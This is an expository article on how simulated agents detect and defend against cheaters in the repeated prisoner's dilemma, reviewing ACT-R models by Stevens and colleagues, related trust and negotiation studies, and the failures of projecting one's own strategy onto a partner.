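# How an agent can detect cheaters by reasoning about its partners, and defend itself against them

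## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what counts as a cheater

Two agents that meet repeatedly can often both gain by helping each other, provided that the giver loses less than the receiver gains each time. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions in response to what it observes, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. An agent that accepts help and gives none does better than its partner for as long as the partner tolerates it, and biologists call an agent that habitually does this a cheater. A cooperative agent therefore needs some way to recognise cheaters before it loses much to them. A fixed rule may be enough, such as refusing to help whoever refused last time. A more demanding method is to reason about the partner by modelling how it chooses, predicting its next move, and cooperating only when the prediction is favourable.

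In *Metacognition in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stevens, Taatgen and Cnossen (2015) gave simulated players the ability to reason about their partners. They concluded that metacognition, roughly "thinking about thinking", helps an agent detect cheaters and defend itself against them. They also warned players against assuming that everyone else plays as they do. They did not design any of the simulated players to cheat, so their conclusion goes somewhat beyond what they tested. Whether it holds also depends on what "cheater" and "metacognition" mean.

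### The game and its payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives up points to help the partner, and a player who defects withholds that help. Stevens and colleagues used the points below, where the first number in each cell is the player's score and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
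|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

When the two players meet only once, defecting against a partner that cooperates earns 10 points, while cooperating earns 1. If the partner defects, defecting loses 1 point and cooperating loses 10. Defecting is better by 9 points in either case, so a player that cares only about its own score doesn't need to predict its partner's move. If the partner reasons the same way, both end up with −1 when both could have had 1.

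Repetition changes the calculation because a defection now can affect what the partner does next. Suppose the partner cooperates as long as the player does, and answers any defection with a defection in the following round. If the player defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 10 points instead of 1 for the defection, a gain of 9. In the next round the partner retaliates, and the player gets −10 instead of 1, a loss of 11. The player takes that loss only if there is a next round. If w is the probability that the two will meet again after any given round, defecting lowers the player's expected score when 11w is greater than 9, or when w is above 9/11 (about 0.82). When w is exactly 9/11, the two can expect to play 5.5 rounds in all.

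The general rule uses a cost c and a benefit b. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes the simplest version, the donation game, in which a cooperator pays c and its partner receives b. Mutual cooperation then gives each player b − c, mutual defection gives each 0, and when only one cooperates it gets −c while the defector gets b. Adding one point to every payoff in the table above yields 2, −9, 11 and 0, which is a donation game with b = 11 and c = 9. A defection saves c at once and forfeits b in the next round with probability w, so cooperation can pay when

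w > c/b.

A player that defects permanently, instead of once, faces the same threshold. Against the retaliating partner it gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. If it always cooperated, it would get b − c per round for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. The expected total, (b − c)/(1 − w), is larger than b exactly when w > c/b.

Under this condition, cooperation can persist among partners that retaliate, but the condition doesn't guarantee that cooperation gets started, since a player surrounded by unconditional defectors gains nothing by being the only one to help. The players must also not know which round is the last. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* specifies a game with no known last round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, nothing deters them from defecting in it. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99,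 nothing deters them from defecting in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Stevens and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds, but their players kept no count of the rounds, so they could not reason backward from the last one.

The payoffs also matter a great deal. The same article on reputation illustrates the dilemma with €3 each for mutual cooperation, €1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, €5 for the defector and nothing for the other. A single defection then gains €2 and loses €3 in the next round, so w need only exceed two thirds. Misplaced trust does much more damage under the points that Stevens and colleagues chose. A player that cooperates with a defector gets 9 points less than if it had also defected, and each round of mutual cooperation is worth only 2 points more than a round of mutual defection, so the player needs five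 rounds of mutual cooperation to make up for one wrong guess.

### Four standard strategies

A strategy is a rule that determines a player's move in every round, usually based on earlier rounds. Almost everything written about the repeated game uses four strategies as reference points.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It won a well-known computer tournament for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited other researchers to submit strategies. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that after the partner defects it still cooperates with probability 1 − c/b, which is 2/11 with the payoffs above. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its move after a round in which it gains points and changes its move otherwise. Always-defect never cooperates.

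The table shows how each strategy plays, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The second column gives its replies to a partner that plays a fixed sequence with one defection. The other columns cover its play against always-defect, assuming that win-stay-lose-shift opens with cooperation.

| Strategy | Replies to C C D C C C | Opening moves against always-defect | Points after 100 rounds against always-defect |
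|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | C D D D | −109 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C C C D C C (in 2 cases out of 11, C in round four) | C D D D, with an occasional C | −271 on average |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C C C D D D | C D C D | −550 |
| Always-defect | D D D D D D | D D D D | −100 |

Against always-defect, tit-for-tat loses ten points in the first round, before it has seen its partner defect, and one point in every round after that. Always-defect finishes with −89. It beats tit-for-tat, but two tit-for-tat players would have earned 100 each. The condition w > c/b captures that comparison.

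The generous version loses more points to defectors because it is more forgiving. It forgives as much as it can without letting permanent defection earn more than cooperation. After the first round, always-defect averages exactly 1 point a round against it, the same as an honest cooperator would.

Win-stay-lose-shift does worst. Against always-defect, it loses 10 points by cooperating, so it switches to defection. Mutual defection loses it a point, so it switches back and loses another 10. Against the fixed sequence, it starts defecting after the partner's one defection, earns 10 points by doing so, and keeps defecting for as long as the partner cooperates. If the partner had defected in return, the strategy would have lost a point and gone back to cooperating.

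### Defection, retaliation and cheating

Whether an agent is a cheater depends on its pattern of moves, so counting its defections is a poor way to judge. In 100 rounds of tit-for-tat against always-defect, tit-for-tat defects 99 times and always-defect 100 times, which makes them hard to tell apart by their totals alone.

The two players differ in what their partners had done before each defection. The tit-for-tat player defected only after its partner did, so its defections were justified retaliation. A cheater is an agent that regularly takes the benefit of others' cooperation without returning it. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a recent review of how people reason morally in terms of agreements, similarly describes the psychological concept of cheating as taking a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. An agent can therefore identify a cheater by how often its partner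 defects after the agent has cooperated. That rate is zero for tit-for-tat and one for always-defect, even when their overall defection rates are nearly the same.

Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. Win-stay-lose-shift never defects after a round in which both players cooperated, but it keeps exploiting a partner that fails to retaliate, so whether it behaves as a cheater depends on its partner. A match between two always-defect players contains no cheating, because neither gives the other any cooperation to exploit. An agent's readiness to cheat shows only when a partner cooperates with it, so the partner has to risk being exploited to find out. A single unprovoked defection is also hard to interpret. It may be the first of many, a test of how the partner reacts, or an error in carrying out an intended cooperation.

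The idea that cooperators need protection against cheaters goes back to the biologist Robert Trivers, whose *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) presented a model in which natural selection favours helping others who help in return and works against the cheater, or "non-reciprocator". Trivers interpreted human trust, suspicion, gratitude and moralistic aggression as adaptations that regulate such exchanges. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extended this idea to reasoning. They proposed that people evolved to handle rules of the form "if you take this benefit, you must meet this requirement", and to look for those who break them. Much of their evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In the standard version, which *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* explains, participants see four cards marked A, T, 4 and 7 and have to test the rule that a card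 with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. Only the A and the 7 can reveal a violation, and about 10% of people pick exactly those two. *Reason and less* reports that accuracy rises from around 6% with an arbitrary rule to around 80% with a social one, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the increase to a specialised mechanism for detecting cheaters, but others disagree. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak explained such results by general schemas for reasoning about permissions and obligations, with no special provision for cheating. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021) argues for giving up the notion of mental modules, which framed much of this debate. The selection task is easier than the repeated game in one respect, because the experimenter supplies the rule, whereas a player has to infer the partner's rule, if there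 is one, from the partner's moves.

### Two senses of "metacognition"

Later work on cheater detection put more weight on intentions. *Adaptive Memory*, a study of how people remember information relevant to survival, notes that the mechanism seems to respond strongly to intentional cheating and less to accidents. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010), in *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading*, start from formal models in which reciprocal altruism is about as stable as altruism between relatives, as long as cooperators can find each other. They suggest that it is nevertheless so rare in nature because it is hard to tell what others intend. On their account, an agent that could reliably read cooperative intent would have most of what it needs for reciprocal altruism.

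Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, aims or strategy and to predict its behaviour from them. Stevens and colleagues describe it as a metacognitive ability, and they use "metacognitive agents" to mean agents that reason about a partner. This use is broader than the strict sense of metacognition, which is an agent's monitoring and control of its own thinking.

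Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, use a strict definition of metacognition, under which a process is metacognitive if it uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process, such as its reliability. Suppose the average firing rate of a group of neurons represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the group indicates how well the neurons agree, and so how reliable the estimate is. The brain is engaging in metacognition if it uses that spread to decide how much weight to give the estimate, but not if it only adjusts its behaviour to the length of the line.

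Shea and colleagues divide metacognition into two systems. System 1 metacognition is fast and automatic, works inside a single agent and need not be conscious. Many animals appear to have it. Rats, pigeons and monkeys that can decline a test are more likely to do so when the discrimination is hard. System 2 metacognition is slower, relies on working memory and produces something a person can report, such as "I'm sure" or "I'm doubtful". They think it is probably unique to humans and hypothesize that its purpose is social. Two people on a shared task can report how confident they are and give more weight to whichever of them has the better view. Experiments on joint perceptual judgments find that pairs decide better when they communicate their confidence.

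This is still different from reading another mind. Theory of mind lets one person infer that another has seen a rabbit, while System 2 metacognition lets a person tell the other how reliable his own sighting is. Shea and colleagues, who give this example, are describing agents that work towards the same end. In a prisoner's dilemma, the partner may gain from misleading the player, so the player cannot simply trust the partner's report about its own state of mind.

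AI research mostly follows the strict usage. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) surveys systems that monitor themselves, typically with a detector that flags a probable error in a model's output and triggers a correction. He finds very little work on the other half of human metacognition, deciding how much effort a problem deserves, and mentions having agents communicate their internal states to each other as a longer-term goal.

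Most of the mechanisms an agent can use against cheaters are metacognitive only in the wide sense, in that they involve reasoning about the partner. These include predicting the partner's next move from its record, separating its accidental moves from its intended ones, and inferring whether it is selfish, altruistic or conditionally cooperative. Projection, the assumption that the partner decides as the agent does, is a faulty form of the same reasoning, though an agent that notices itself projecting is already examining its own thinking. Setting a level of suspicion can involve both senses, because the right level depends on what the partner seems to be and on how often the agent misjudges partners. Noticing that its model of the partner has stopped working is metacognition in the strict sense. The agent's response to a recognised cheater need not be metacognitive at all. For example, an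 agent playing tit-for-tat can retaliate without representing its partner's thinking or its own.

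## Predicting a partner from its record of moves

An agent can predict its partner's next move by remembering what the partner did the last time the game was in the same state. *Using a cognitive architecture in educational and recreational games* (Taatgen and de Weerd, 2016) illustrates this with a program that plays rock-paper-scissors. The program stores pairs of consecutive moves by its partner, such as rock followed by paper. When the partner has just played rock, the program recalls the strongest stored pair that begins with rock, predicts the second move in that pair, and plays the move that beats it.

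Stevens and colleagues built one of their simulated players, the "modeler", on the same principle. But in the prisoner's dilemma, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, defecting always scores higher in the current round, whatever the partner does, so the agent can't choose its move from the prediction alone. They therefore had the modeler make the move it predicts its partner will make. As long as its predictions are right, it never cooperates with a partner that defects, so nobody exploits it.

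### How the modeler chooses a move

In each round, both players cooperate, only the modeler does, only the partner does, or neither does. The modeler records what its partner does after each of these four outcomes. Each record contains both players' moves in one round and the partner's move in the next. For example, the modeler may have defected while its partner cooperated, and the partner then defected.

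Before each move, the modeler tries to retrieve a record that begins with the outcome of the last round. The third part of that record is the move it predicts its partner will make, and the modeler makes the same move. If the partner then makes a different move, the modeler stores a new record with the partner's actual move. If it can't retrieve a matching record, it moves at random. This always happens in the first round, because the modeler starts with no records and no assumptions about its partner's strategy.

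When two matching records disagree, the modeler must choose between them. Stevens and colleagues left this choice to ACT-R, a theory of human cognition that researchers can run as a computer program. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* describes ACT-R's two kinds of memory. Declarative memory holds facts in units called chunks, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle, as if-then rules, which can retrieve chunks. The modeler's records are chunks, and its rules retrieve one and copy the predicted move. The modeler thus learns by storing particular cases and recalling those that fit the present situation, which psychologists call instance-based learning.

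Every chunk has a level of activation, and ACT-R retrieves the matching chunk whose activation is highest at that moment. For a chunk that the agent has used n times, the activation is

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d) + noise.

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use, and d is the rate at which a use fades. Creating or retrieving a chunk counts as a use. The noise is a random number from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on zero, with its spread set by a parameter s. Stevens and colleagues set d to 0.5 and s to 0.25, which *Learning the dynamics of Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Yu and Gonzalez, 2016) gives as standard values for ACT-R.

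Suppose the modeler has two records of what its partner did after mutual defection. In the first, the partner cooperated, and the modeler used this record 1 round ago and 4 rounds ago. In the second, the partner defected, and the modeler used this record 2 rounds ago. With d at 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. Before noise, the first record has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5) = 0.41 and the second has ln(0.71) = −0.35. In Yu and Gonzalez's model, the chance of retrieving a chunk is proportional to e^(B/(s√2)), where B is taken here as the activation before noise. The modeler therefore retrieves the first record, and cooperates, about 89% of the time. Measuring time in seconds instead of rounds would change both activations by the same amount, without affecting the comparison.

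### Following a partner that changes strategy

Old uses count for less than recent ones. A record that the modeler used 16 and 25 rounds ago has an activation of ln(0.25 + 0.2) = −0.80, while a record it used once, in the last round, has an activation of 0. One recent observation therefore outweighs these two old ones, although a simple count would favour the old ones. Stevens and colleagues argue that this should let the modeler keep up with a partner that changes strategy without warning, but they didn't simulate such a partner.

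The equation also slows this adjustment because it counts each retrieval of a record as a use, so the modeler strengthens an outdated record each time it relies on one. The partner's unexpected move strengthens the competing record in the same round, so the two gain about equally and the old one stays ahead. The modeler may repeat its mistake several times before the newer record overtakes the old one.

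A partner that switches from steady cooperation to steady defection is easier to follow, because its defections lead to joint outcomes that the modeler has no records of. Suppose both players have cooperated for 20 rounds and the partner then defects for good. The modeler cooperates in round 21 and loses 10 points. It has never seen what this partner does after exploiting it, so it moves at random next. It also moves at random after the first mutual defection. From then on it has records for both situations, and it defects because they all predict defection. On average, it cooperates with the defector twice, counting round 21.

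Stevens and colleagues left always-defect out of their simulations, but the same rules can be used to calculate how the modeler would do against it. If retrieval never fails once a record exists, the modeler would waste 1.375 cooperative moves on average and finish 100 rounds with about −112 points, close to tit-for-tat's −109. Prediction thus protects the modeler from an outright cheater about as well as simple retaliation would.

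An earlier program by Hingston and colleagues (2007) also played the repeated prisoner's dilemma by modelling its partner, and Stevens and colleagues credit it with success against a variety of other agents. They say the modeler differs by predicting a specific move for the partner in the current round and by giving recent rounds more weight. The modeler was also built on a theory of human memory, partly to reproduce the flexibility and variability of human play, which Hingston and colleagues were not trying to do.

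### A baseline that looks only at its own payoffs

To test whether reasoning about the partner helps, Stevens and colleagues compared their agent with one that doesn't try to learn how its partner plays. They used a model that Lebiere, Wallach and West had published in 2000, and called it the "self-payoff" agent. It also runs on ACT-R and fits human behaviour well in the prisoner's dilemma and other games with two players and two moves.

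The self-payoff agent has four chunks, one for each joint outcome with its payoffs. Before each move, it retrieves the more active of the two outcomes in which it defects, then the more active of the two in which it cooperates, and makes the move with the higher payoff for itself. Defecting yields either 10 points or −1, and cooperating yields either 1 or −10. The agent therefore cooperates only when it retrieves −1 for defecting and 1 for cooperating, which means it expects its partner to punish defection and not to exploit cooperation.

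These expectations can reinforce themselves. Recalling an outcome makes it more active in memory, even if it never occurs in the game. If the agent happens to recall being exploited a few times early on, that memory grows stronger, and the agent may never cooperate often enough to learn that cooperation is safe. When two self-payoff agents played each other, both cooperated in 92% of rounds in some runs and in none in others. Overall, the agent defected 73% of the time.

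The game's payoffs also discourage cooperation. Yu and Gonzalez simulated a similar learner, one that knows only its own moves and payoffs, in games with many different payoffs. They compared the games using an index that the psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1967, which divides the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection by the gap between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and being exploited. When two such learners met, 44.5% of them cooperated in the last of 100 rounds if the index was 0.8, but 4% to 8% did in two games where it was 0.1. The payoffs that Stevens and colleagues used give (1 + 1)/(10 + 10), which is also 0.1. A payoff-only learner would probably have been a stronger competitor in a game with a higher index.

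### Results against five partners

Stevens and colleagues ran 15 pairings, in which three learning agents each played against a copy of themselves, the other two learning agents, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. The third learning agent predicts its partner's move by working out what it would do in the partner's place. Each pairing consisted of 1,000 runs of 100 rounds. The table shows average scores and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated. Two players that cooperate throughout earn 100 points each.

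| Partner | Modeler's score | Self-payoff agent's score | Joint cooperation with the modeler | Joint cooperation with the self-payoff agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-payoff agent | −46 | −56 | 29% | 13% |
| Perspective-taking agent | −61 | 27 | 13% | 10% |
| Modeler | −1 | −19 | 45% | 29% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | −58 | 51% | 11% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 103 | 250 | 97% | 53% |

The modeler brought about more joint cooperation than the baseline with every partner, but its own scores were mixed. It scored higher than the self-payoff agent against three partners and lower against two, and much lower against one of the two, win-stay-lose-shift. The self-payoff agent earned its 250 points there by exploiting win-stay-lose-shift, which keeps returning to cooperation against a frequent defector. The self-payoff agent also outscored the modeler when they played each other, −19 to −46. The evidence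 that predicting a partner encourages cooperation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves the predicting agent's own score.

The modeler reached 97% joint cooperation with win-stay-lose-shift but only 51% with tit-for-tat, although both fixed strategies are willing to cooperate. Stevens and colleagues explain that early defections by tit-for-tat lead the modeler to expect more defections, while win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation after a mutual defection.

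After both players defect, win-stay-lose-shift cooperates. The modeler records this, so the next time both defect, it predicts cooperation and cooperates too. After mutual cooperation, win-stay-lose-shift repeats its move. The modeler records that as well, and the two cooperate for the rest of the game. They reach this lasting cooperation within a few rounds, whatever random moves the modeler makes at the start.

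Because tit-for-tat copies its partner, the correct prediction is always whatever the modeler did in the previous round. The modeler makes the move it predicts, so it ends up repeating its own last move, whether that was cooperation or defection. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the early defections that the modeler learns from are copies of its own random ones. If tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and the modeler moves at random only when an outcome is new to it, the pair settles into permanent cooperation with a probability of 17/32, or 53%, and into permanent defection otherwise. This is close to the 51% in the simulations. When the pair settles into defection, the modeler loses a point every round even though its predictions are all correct.

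### What the modeler leaves out

As the tit-for-tat result suggests, the main limit that Stevens and colleagues acknowledge is that the modeler imitates the move it predicts and never compares the payoffs of its options. They suggest having it also predict how the partner would respond to each of its possible moves, then choose the move with the best immediate and future payoffs. The records it already keeps would be enough for this. Against tit-for-tat, such an agent could work out that one cooperative move would end a run of mutual defection. Five rounds of mutual cooperation would make up for the payoff lost on that move.

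The same improvement could turn the modeler into a cheater. Permanent defection against win-stay-lose-shift earns an average of 4.5 points a round, while mutual cooperation earns 1. An agent that predicted this partner's responses and maximised its own payoff would exploit it, and the modeler avoids doing so only because it imitates instead of maximising.

Imitating a prediction is also different from retaliating. Suppose a partner defects only in every tenth round. After mutual cooperation this partner nearly always cooperates again, so the modeler keeps predicting cooperation. The partner also returns to cooperation right after each defection, so the modeler learns to expect that too and cooperates straight after being exploited. Once this pattern has settled, the partner gets 19 points every ten rounds and the modeler gets −1. Tit-for-tat would answer each defection with one of its own,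 and both players would get 8. Stevens and colleagues didn't simulate a partner like this, but their rules imply that the modeler can have an accurate record of an occasional exploiter and still not defend itself, because it acts only on the partner's most likely next move.

The modeler also does not represent what its partner knows or believes. Its theory of mind is a list of moves and the moves that followed them. This is enough in a game with two possible moves, both visible to the other player. Stevens and colleagues expect more complex tasks to require representing beliefs, and they note that with more kinds of behaviour to watch, an agent may struggle to tell which ones matter.

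### Later versions and tests with people

The 2015 simulations didn't involve people. Stevens and colleagues were planning an experiment with people, which they described as a much stronger test because people use a variety of strategies and change them during a game. The journal version, *Instance‐Based Models of Metacognition in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), compares the same kinds of agents and reaches the same conclusions. Taatgen and de Weerd released code for the modeler's project and the Lebiere model as examples for programmers. No later experiment seems to have tested the modeler itself against people, but two studies tested closely related agents.

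Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, tested a model that stores the same three-part records as the modeler and uses them to predict its partner's next move. It learns from experience which reply brings the greatest reward, rather than imitating the predicted move. What counts as a reward depends on two running totals, called trust and trust-invest. Trust rises whenever the partner cooperates and falls whenever it defects. Trust-invest rises after mutual defection and falls when the partner exploits a cooperative move. While trust is positive, the model favors moves that bring a good result for both players. When only trust-invest is positive, it favors moves that raise the partner's payoff, in effect offering to cooperate. When neither is positive, it favors moves that maximize its own payoff relative to its partner's.

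The team published the model's predictions before recruiting 320 people online. Each person played two 50-round games, which were both the prisoner's dilemma, both Chicken (where mutual defection is the worst result for both players), or one of each. Participants believed their partner was another person, but it was a program that followed either tit-for-tat or a less forgiving hybrid of tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Extra random cooperation made some partners more trustworthy, and extra random defection made others less so. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the more trustworthy partners at 4.02 on average, and in the less trustworthy ones at 3.29.

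Across all 16 conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.66. The best of five versions without the trust totals reached only 0.50, and a version with the first total but not the second reached 0.61. The correlation was 0.96 when people played the prisoner's dilemma twice against the less trustworthy hybrid, but about zero in three of the conditions that began with Chicken. Even against the less trustworthy hybrid, which often exploited them, people occasionally tried cooperating again. The version without the second total made fewer such attempts. A memory of the partner's moves therefore seems to explain only part of how people treat an unreliable partner, because they may give it another chance that its record doesn't justify.

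The Groningen group's later agent did play against people, but in a negotiation. Stevens, Daamen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills*, used the Game of Nines, in which two players divide nine points. Each has a private minimum, and a player's profit is whatever it receives above that minimum. If they don't agree, neither gets anything. The agent compares each of its partner's moves with 30 stored examples of cooperative, aggressive and neutral bargaining, and tracks whether cooperative or aggressive moves have been more active in memory. It then adopts the same style as its partner, without predicting a specific next move.

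In simulations, this agent did well against both a fair scripted bargainer and an unfair one. The unfair bargainer heavily exploited a version that always cooperated, and a version that was always aggressive did badly against the fair bargainer. When 21 people played the same two bargainers, only the top quarter clearly adjusted their style to the one they faced, and the adaptive agent matched their results best. Most of the other people were aggressive towards both bargainers.

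People proved harder to handle than the scripted bargainers. In pilot tests, a few participants got the agent to use its cooperative style when it should have been aggressive, and exploited it. The team then changed the agent's stored examples so that it could walk away from a bad deal. In the main experiment, the revised agent averaged 13.9 points against people, about the same as people earned against each other. Its partners earned only 9.7 points, compared with 15.3 for people whose partner was human. The agent chose its cooperative style in only 32% of rounds, which suggests that the changes had made it too suspicious. The agent also couldn't see its partner's minimum and had to estimate it from its own past minimums, so a partner that held out for more because it needed more could look greedy.

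## The mistake of assuming that the partner plays as oneself does

The negotiating agent couldn't see its partner's minimum, so it guessed from its own. An agent can also model a partner entirely by projection, assuming that the partner decides as it does and keeping no record of the partner's actions. Some psychologists think people understand each other this way. According to the simulation theory of mind, people predict what someone else will do by imagining themselves in that person's position and seeing what they would choose.

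Stevens and colleagues based their third learning agent, which they called "opponent-perspective", on this theory. It is the perspective-taking agent in the results above, and it led them to warn against assuming that everyone plays alike.

### How the perspective-taking agent decides

The agent has the same four memories as the self-payoff agent, one for each joint outcome, and almost the same rules, except that it compares its partner's payoffs instead of its own. It recalls the more active of the two outcomes in which the partner defects, then the more active of the two in which the partner cooperates. It predicts that the partner will choose whichever move gives the partner the higher payoff, and then, like the modeler, it makes the same move itself.

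It therefore predicts cooperation only when the two outcomes it recalls are mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If it recalls either player exploiting the other, it predicts defection and defects.

The self-payoff agent actually chooses its moves by this calculation, so Stevens and colleagues expected the perspective-taking agent to predict them easily.

### Misplaced trust in the self-payoff agent

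The perspective-taking agent averaged −147 points against the self-payoff agent, the worst score in the study, while its partner averaged 27. In 12% of rounds, the perspective-taking agent cooperated and its partner defected. It lost 10 points in each of those rounds, which alone added up to 120 points per game.

Most of the damage occurred in runs where the self-payoff agent almost never cooperated, so the perspective-taking agent had hardly any experience of its partner cooperating. Before every move, the perspective-taking agent recalled one of the two outcomes in which its partner cooperates, and these outcomes gained strength only from being recalled. Whichever became stronger by chance grew stronger still with each recall. If it was mutual cooperation, the agent went on assuming that cooperation would earn its partner 1 point, even if the two had never cooperated with each other.

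The rules also imply that the partner's defections can't correct this. Suppose mutual cooperation has got ahead and the partner defects in every round. When the agent recalls mutual defection, it predicts cooperation, cooperates, and gains an experience of being exploited. When it recalls being exploited, it predicts defection, defects, and gains an experience of mutual defection. Either way, each memory gains one use per round, one from recall and the other from experience. Neither can get far ahead of the other, so the agent keeps returning to cooperation and loses 10 points each time. The modeler would usually stop after one or two such losses.

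Each of these cooperative moves also strengthened the self-payoff agent's memory of earning 10 points by defecting, which made it even less likely to cooperate.

The perspective-taking agent was right about how its partner made decisions, but it didn't know what its partner remembered. It used its own memories in place of the chance recollections that made the self-payoff agent so unlikely to cooperate in some runs. The abstract of *Instance‐Based Models of Metacognition in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same explanation, that the agent lacked important information about its partner.

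The perspective-taking agent struggled to predict even an exact copy of itself. Two such agents averaged −37 points each, give or take 22, and both cooperated in only 7% of rounds, the lowest rate of all 15 pairings. These figures imply that the copies made opposite moves in roughly half of the rounds, though the wide margin of error makes this a loose estimate. The copies used identical rules, but their memories had separate histories and separate random noise.

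### Misplaced suspicion of cooperative partners

When the agent trusted the self-payoff agent, it treated a cheater as a cooperator, which is a miss. Against the two fixed strategies, it mostly made the opposite error, a false alarm. It averaged −56 points against tit-for-tat, and both players cooperated in 13% of rounds. Tit-for-tat would have cooperated in every round if the agent had done the same. Stevens and colleagues explain that the immediate payoffs favour defection, so an agent that expects its partner to compare them will usually expect the partner to defect.

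Win-stay-lose-shift suffered most from this mistake. In 38% of rounds both players defected, in another 38% only the perspective-taking agent did, and in 19% both cooperated. The agent had often seen its partner lose 10 points by cooperating, and it predicted that a player with such losses would stop cooperating. But win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation after every mutual defection. The agent would have seen this from a simple record of its partner's moves, but it doesn't keep one.

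The mistake earned the agent an average of 335 points, the highest score in the study, while its partner, win-stay-lose-shift, lost about 370. The agent defected in two thirds of the rounds in which its partner cooperated, so anyone judging by its moves would call it a cheater. But it was only following its rules, which were to match the move it expected, and it exploited its partner because it kept expecting the wrong move.

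### Which of the three agents did best

Stevens and colleagues concluded that the modeler earned more for itself than the self-payoff agent and was better at bringing about cooperation. Their published results, when added up, support the claim about cooperation, but whether the modeler earned more depends on which partners are included.

| Agent | Points against all five partners | Points without win-stay-lose-shift | Points without win-stay-lose-shift and the perspective-taking agent | Average joint cooperation, all five partners |
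|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-payoff agent | 144 | −106 | −133 | 23% |
| Perspective-taking agent | 28 | −307 | −270 | 12% |
| Modeler | 4 | −99 | −38 | 47% |

Over all five partners, the self-payoff agent comes first and the modeler comes last, behind even the agent that Stevens and colleagues count as a failure. Both outscored the modeler because they exploited win-stay-lose-shift, while the modeler cooperated with it.

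If we leave out the games against win-stay-lose-shift, the modeler leads the self-payoff agent by 7 points, well within the margin of error. That lead includes the games against the perspective-taking agent, where the self-payoff agent earned 27 points, partly by exploiting its partner, and the modeler lost 61. If we leave out those games too, the modeler leads by 95 points, far more than chance would explain.

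The ranking therefore depends on whether gains from exploiting a weak cooperator should count. They should if the aim is to collect as many points as possible from partners that can neither leave nor learn. But they are a poor measure of how well an agent protects itself from cheaters, because win-stay-lose-shift threatened none of the three agents. With that partner excluded, the perspective-taking agent does far worse than the other two, so the case against projection is stronger than the case for the modeler based on its earnings.

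### A projecting agent in a trust game

Projection had already failed in another ACT-R model. *Building a Cognitive Model of Social Trust Within ACT-R* (Kennedy and Krueger, 2013) uses a turn-based game. The first mover can take a sure payoff, the same for both players, or trust the other player with the decision. The trusted player can reciprocate, so that both gain, or defect, taking a large payoff and leaving the first mover with nothing. The players swap roles as the games go on.

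Their agent chose whatever gave it the highest payoff in the current game. When its partner trusted it, it defected because that gave it more. When it moved first, it imagined itself in the partner's position, found that it would defect there, and so refused to trust and took the sure payoff. Stevens and colleagues loosely summarise this behaviour as always defecting. Only the refusal to trust came from projection. A trusted player has nothing left to predict, so the agent defected purely to maximise its immediate payoff.

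Kennedy and Krueger compared the agent's choices with those of 44 people, each paired with a stranger of the same sex. Almost all the pairs played 36 games, with each player in a separate brain scanner. By their counts, first movers trusted in 86% of games and their partners reciprocated in 87% of those, so trust was reciprocated in 74.5% of all games. An agent that expected every partner to defect would have been wrong about most of these people. It would have been right about one pair, in which the players trusted each other 27 times and neither ever reciprocated.

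A rule with no theory of mind, which always trusts and always reciprocates, matched people's choices in 74.5% of games. Kennedy and Krueger found this unsatisfying because the rule can't explain why people sometimes withheld trust or defected. It would also leave an agent defenceless against a partner like those in the pair that never reciprocated.

### Do people project?

There is evidence that people's expectations of others resemble their own behaviour, although this evidence doesn't always show that projection is the cause. *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (Kelley and Stahelski, 1970) infers from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that competitive people believe everyone is competitive, while cooperative people expect others to vary. Psychologists call this the triangle hypothesis.

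One explanation for competitors' beliefs about other people is the way other people respond to them. A cooperative person who meets both cooperative and competitive partners sees both kinds of behaviour. A competitive person defects, and even cooperative partners then defect in self-defence. The competitor sees defection everywhere and takes it as evidence about human nature, although some of it is retaliation. The belief would come from experience that the competitor's own behaviour has distorted.

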